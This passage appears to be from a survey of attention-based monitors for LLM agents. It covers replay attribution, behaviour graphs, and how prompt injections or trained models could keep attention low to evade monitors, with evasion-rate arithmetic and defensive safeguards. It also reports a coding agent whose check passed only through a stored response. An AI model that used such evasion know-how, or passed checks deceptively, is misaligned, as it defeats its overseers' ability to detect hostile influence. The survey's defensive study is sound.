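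Thirteen language models each diagnosed 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five models also supervised live runs, where they could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards but only 30.6 when it had to prevent them. Other models showed no clear gap. An operator should therefore test a live supervisor on live runs.

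A successful repair does not prove that the repaired step was the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed. Canale and Soulis make this point themselves, and they use no attention scores.

The same procedure could measure the influence of a text. An investigator would restore the state before step 3, replace the hostile instruction on the page with a neutral sentence, and run the agent again. This captures both direct and relayed influence, including through summaries. In the invented example, the agent would make the call in 43% of runs with the instruction and 8% without it. With 50 runs of each version, the difference of 35 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

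Replay requires an environment that the investigator can restore, which excludes many real tasks. The investigator can't unsend an email, for example, and a website may have changed since the run. The same version of the model must also still be available. *SIRCA* (2026) avoids reruns by using fixed rules and a language model's judgment to locate the cause of a failure from the recorded run alone. This method is easier to apply, but it lacks replay's direct evidence of what the agent would have done.

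### Linking decisions to logged sources

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) organises the log into an evidence-grounded behavior graph, which keeps each message, tool call and result with its original location. Fixed rules group these into activities, each with a demand, an action and a response, and then group the activities by task. Building the graph requires neither attention weights nor a language model. A language model then reads it and reports decisions that the user should check.

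One test uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only the part before the objection and has to find the decision and the evidence for it. Averaged over eight models, the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 50.5% of sessions with the raw log and 56.4% with the graph. All eight models improved with the graph, but the best reached only 61%.

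They also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a check of an online service had passed only because the agent reused a stored response. With the graph, Codex told the user that nobody had tested the live connection, but it did not mention the problem without the graph. Five selected cases can't show how often the graph would help, but this finding is easy to verify from the log.

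### Attention, logs and replay for the same question

Suppose an auditor asks whether the page at step 3 caused the agent to read the key at step 9.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost | Available before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Whether the page reached the agent before the call | Very low | Yes |
| Data-flow record | Which sources a value could have come from | Changes to the agent's software | Yes |
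| Attention from the call | Which visible text the model attended to | Under a second in published monitors | Yes, if the software waits |
| Attention saved at every step | Possible routes through plans and summaries | Recording throughout the run | Yes |
| Removal from the final context | Direct influence on this call | One pass per span | Yes, with a longer delay |
| Replay from step 3 | Total influence, with a margin of error | Dozens of partial runs | Only in a copy of the environment |

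The log, unlike attention, can rule out the page as a cause of the call if the page and everything derived from it reached the agent only after the call. If any of this material arrived earlier, the log can't show whether the page caused the call.

A data-flow record tracks how values move between tools. If the software copies an address from a contacts tool straight into an email, the record proves where the address came from. But when the model writes new text after reading a page, the record can only list everything the model had read as a possible source. Attention adds the most to ordinary records in this case, because it can rank those possible sources.

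For the SSH key, the auditor could use the log to list the texts that arrived before step 9, then use the attention saved at steps 4 and 9 to choose two or three to test by replay. A customer of a proprietary model has no attention weights but can still replay the run with each suspicious text replaced in turn. With ten texts and 50 runs per version, including the original, this takes 550 partial runs, compared with 100 for a single text.

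## Whether attention evidence can be made to mislead

In the SSH key case, the auditor replays only the few texts that drew the most attention. If somebody had kept attention to the hostile page low, the auditor would never test it. A developer might do this through training, or an outsider through the wording of the page. It might also happen unintentionally if training rewarded low scores.

### A developer who trains the model

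A developer controls the model's weights, and so controls both where the model attends and how it uses the information there. To mislead anyone with attention scores, the developer would need a reason to hide an influence on the model's actions and an audience that accepts the scores without testing them.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a classifier can be trained to produce misleading attention. During training, they penalised attention to words the classifier needed. One classifier distinguished surgeons from other physicians, using biographies in which gender was a useful clue. Another identified a person's gender, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. A third judged film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, and the penalty covered every word of the review itself.

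| Task and model | Attention to the chosen words | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model trained without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, recurrent network | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Occupation, BERT | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Gender, BERT | 80.8% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |
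| Film reviews, BERT | 59.0% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 50.4% |

The gender task is the clearest case, because no model could reach 99.9% accuracy there without using the pronouns. On film reviews, the recurrent network lost much of its accuracy while BERT lost none. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the simpler models were too small to stay accurate while keeping attention off the words they were trained not to attend to. If so, today's much larger models would have even less trouble doing both.

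Performance sometimes dropped more when the model had to generate text. In English-to-German translation, cutting attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, which measures similarity to a reference translation, from 24.4 to 20.6. A milder cut, to 7.0%, lowered the score by only 0.7 points. Agents also generate their tool calls, so hiding what influenced a call might make it somewhat less accurate.

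The altered attention maps also fooled people. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each model, with the most-attended words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the altered model's, although both models relied on it. They rated the altered maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

The check needed to expose such a model depends on how the pronouns kept their influence. After training, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent network still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time because it had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model that could not pass information between words fell to about 50%. It had been compensating for small attention weights with longer word vectors. Deleting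 the pronouns from the text should expose both models, while weighting attention by the value vector would probably expose only the simpler one.

#### What is known for current models

No one seems to have published a comparable experiment on a large model that calls tools. In the MINDGUARD paper, Wang and colleagues argue that total attention over all heads and layers remains a stable signal even if someone can manipulate a single head. The BERT results weaken this argument when the threat is the developer. In one version of the occupation task, the largest share of attention any head gave to the gender words fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The attention figures cover only attention from the token BERT uses for its answer, and Pruthi and colleagues did not trace how the gender words still influenced that answer.

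Hiding attention would be harder for an agent's developer. The classifiers only had to hide attention to a short list of words, whereas an agent may read thousands of tokens from sources that nobody knew about during training. Hiding one known influence, such as a preference for the developer's own tools, seems more feasible than hiding the influence of every possible injection.

### Training that rewards a clean record

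Attention evidence could also become misleading without any intention to deceive. Suppose an agent is trained with a reward of 1 point for finishing a task and a penalty of 0.5 whenever an attention monitor raises an alarm. It can avoid the penalty either by ignoring injected instructions or by following them in a way that keeps the monitor's score too low to raise an alarm. If it finishes the user's task either way, both behaviours earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the safe one.

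Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers are the best available evidence for this risk, because they had no aims of their own and only adapted to a penalty on attention. That penalty acted directly on the attention weights, whereas a reward at the end of an agent's run is a much less precise signal, so the effect might be slower or weaker in agents. Choosing among trained versions creates some of the same pressure. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms may have picked the safest version or the one whose attention the monitor interprets least accurately.

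A model would need information about the monitor to manage its attention deliberately. It would also have to predict the score and control its attention well enough to change that score. AISI found that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. There seems to be no similar evidence about attention weights.

A model that works against its overseers may pass these monitors without disguising its attention. Suppose training has left an agent with a tendency to collect credentials, and it reads the SSH key without any hostile text in its context. The choice of ReadFile might have scores of 0.40 for the user's request, 0.45 for ReadFile's own description and 0.02 for the highest-scoring uncalled tool. MINDGUARD's ratio is then 0.02/0.85, or about 0.02, and the call passes. The scores may be accurate, since no other tool influenced the call.

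### An outsider who writes text the agent reads

An outsider can't change the model's weights, so they have to find text that steers the action while keeping the score normal. They usually need some way to estimate the score, such as a copy of the model or repeated chances to see which attempts get blocked.

The need for attention sets a limit on how well text can hide, because a span has no effect unless something attends to it. In a simplified case, only direct attention from one position matters, and the hostile text must raise ReadFile's score by an amount Δ. If no head's projected value for that text exceeds V, then

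Σₕ aₕ ≥ Δ/V

where aₕ is the attention that head h gives to the text. With Δ = 2 and V = 4, the weights must add up to at least 0.5. The outsider has to work with whatever values the model produces, while a developer can train the model to produce larger ones and so lower the limit.

But the limit may be far too low to help a monitor. A total of 0.5 spread over 1,024 heads averages about 0.0005 per head, which could easily be indistinguishable from the attention to harmless text. The text can also affect the final call through other tokens, in which case much of the attention to it occurs at positions that a monitor of that call doesn't read. So although the limit rules out perfect concealment, the text could still go undetected by a particular score.

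#### Tests with informed attackers

Some experiments suggest that attackers have difficulty hiding from attention-based methods in practice. Wang and colleagues report that their method, AttnTrace, held up against an attacker who knew the model's parameters and optimised the attack against the method. *PISanitizer* (2025), which uses attention to find and remove injected text, reports that its defence also remained effective, and suggests that an attacker's goal of steering the model conflicts with the goal of suppressing attention to the injected text.

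These results are encouraging, but failing to find a text that works doesn't prove that none exists. AttnTrace also has an easier task than a live monitor. It starts from an output already known to be bad and returns the five most-attended passages, so to hide the hostile text, an attacker has to push it below several harmless passages. A live monitor with a fixed threshold has to detect whether anything is wrong.

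Attention has an advantage over asking the model which texts it used. As the AttnTrace paper points out, injected text can mislead a model into citing the wrong source. A model can follow an instruction about what to cite far more easily than one about where its heads should attend.

An outsider might also want a competitor's tool to get a high attention score, so that an operator wrongly blames it. The papers on MINDGUARD and AttnLocate don't test for this. The obvious check is to remove the blamed tool's description and rerun the agent, because the agent should still act the same way if the description wasn't the cause.

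### What the published monitors assume

MINDGUARD and AttnLocate both assume that the agent may misread hostile text but does not itself work against the user. Neither paper tests its monitor against an attacker who knows about it.

In MINDGUARD's threat model, the attacker controls only the descriptions on their own server. Wang and colleagues also discuss an attacker who tries to keep attention low. They argue that this attacker would need attention to the poisoned tool to be negligible in every layer, and that attention this low would conflict with steering the call. They call the argument "a heuristic, not a formal proof". But the attacker doesn't need negligible attention, only a score below the alarm threshold. At τ = 0.5, a hostile description can score up to half as much as the user's request and the called tool combined without setting off the alarm.

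They also argue that attackers will rarely have the information they need, because MINDGUARD is mainly for companies that keep their models private. But all the models in their tests have public weights, and they list organisations that run open models as a second group of users. An attacker who targets those organisations can run their own copies of the model and the monitor. The evidence from less obvious attacks is the two instructions described earlier, about the email and the longitude, and both had lower ratios than explicit attacks usually do.

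Gao and colleagues describe AttnLocate's attacker as strong in the sense that it can change the external text at any position. But the attacks came from two existing benchmarks and were not designed to get past AttnLocate.

Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors. They selected their strengthened attacks by whether the model obeyed them, and the attacker never saw a detector's score. They leave attacks adapted to the detectors to future work.

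#### Why a high score says little about a determined attacker

An AUROC or detection rate is an average over the attacks in a test set, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks and an attacker can try 50 wordings on a private copy of the system. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the attacker can then use only that one. The calculation leaves out the possibility that wordings that evade the monitor may also be less likely to manipulate the agent. This could make the attacker's task much harder, but the published detection rates don't measure it.

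*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that detection rates for existing jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, fell to near zero against fully informed attackers. MINDGUARD measures something different, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. But it is another reason for caution, because it shows that good results on fixed attacks guarantee little against informed attackers.

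Qin and colleagues tested their attention-based detector against attackers who took its score into account, so testing against informed attackers is feasible. Until someone does the same for MINDGUARD and AttnLocate, their published rates apply to attackers who don't know about the monitor or don't adapt to it. Many real attackers may fall into one of these groups, especially while few agents have such monitors.

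### Safeguards

#### Keep the score out of training

Developers should not use a monitor's score to reward a model, filter training data or choose between versions of a model. They can still penalise the agent for reading a key without permission, because the log records whether it did. If a score has already affected training, the developer should say so and stop treating low values as evidence of safety. Pruthi and colleagues also note that even if ordinary attention weights offer some insight, using it depends on knowing the model's training objective.

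#### Test calls that the monitor passed

Removing spans from flagged calls finds false alarms. To find hidden influence, an operator also has to test unflagged calls, and should choose them at random. If hostile text drove 1% of the unflagged calls, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 20 spans per call, this takes 6,300 forward passes, which an operator could spread over weeks. If the share were 0.1%, the chance would fall to 26%, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from calls that read secrets or send money.

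These tests should remove groups of spans as well as single spans. If a dangerous call stays likely no matter what the operator removes, that is also a warning.

#### Combine signals that fail differently

*PIShield* (2025) reads the residual stream instead of attention, and reports that it missed few attacks even when the attacker had full access to the model and the detector. In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, PIShield detected failed attacks better, while Attention Tracker detected successful ones better. Suppose two such monitors each miss 10% of attacks and flag 2% of harmless calls. If their errors are independent, raising an alarm whenever either does would reduce misses to 1% and increase false alarms to about 4%. An attacker who targets both could make them miss the same attacks, so 1% is an optimistic estimate.

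How the operator connects detectors also matters. The AttnTrace paper used attention to select three passages from a long context and passed only those to another detector. With DataSentinel, which has its own trained model, false alarms fell from 100% to 6%, but the combination missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on their type. With Attention Tracker, the AUROC for one basic attack rose from 0.70 to 0.95. These gains are useful against ordinary attacks, but hostile text that drew too little attention to be selected would never reach the second detector. Running a detector separately on all the external text avoids this problem, if that detector can handle long contexts.

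#### Keep access limits that don't depend on attention

If the operating system denies the agent access to the SSH key, the agent can't read it, whatever the model attended to. Wang and colleagues present MINDGUARD as a complement to access-control systems such as CaMeL. In their example, CaMeL requires the user to supply an email's recipient. A poisoned description supplies the attacker's address instead, but CaMeL records the address as coming from the user because its trusted planner wrote it. MINDGUARD traces the address to the description and blocks the email.

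In that arrangement, the access rule is only as reliable as the attention score. Ordinary software could instead check whether the address appears in the user's message or in a list of approved contacts, and ask the user if it appears in neither. Tool-Guard, the defence proposed in *Think Twice Before You Act*, protects against poisoned descriptions in a different way, through isolated planning.
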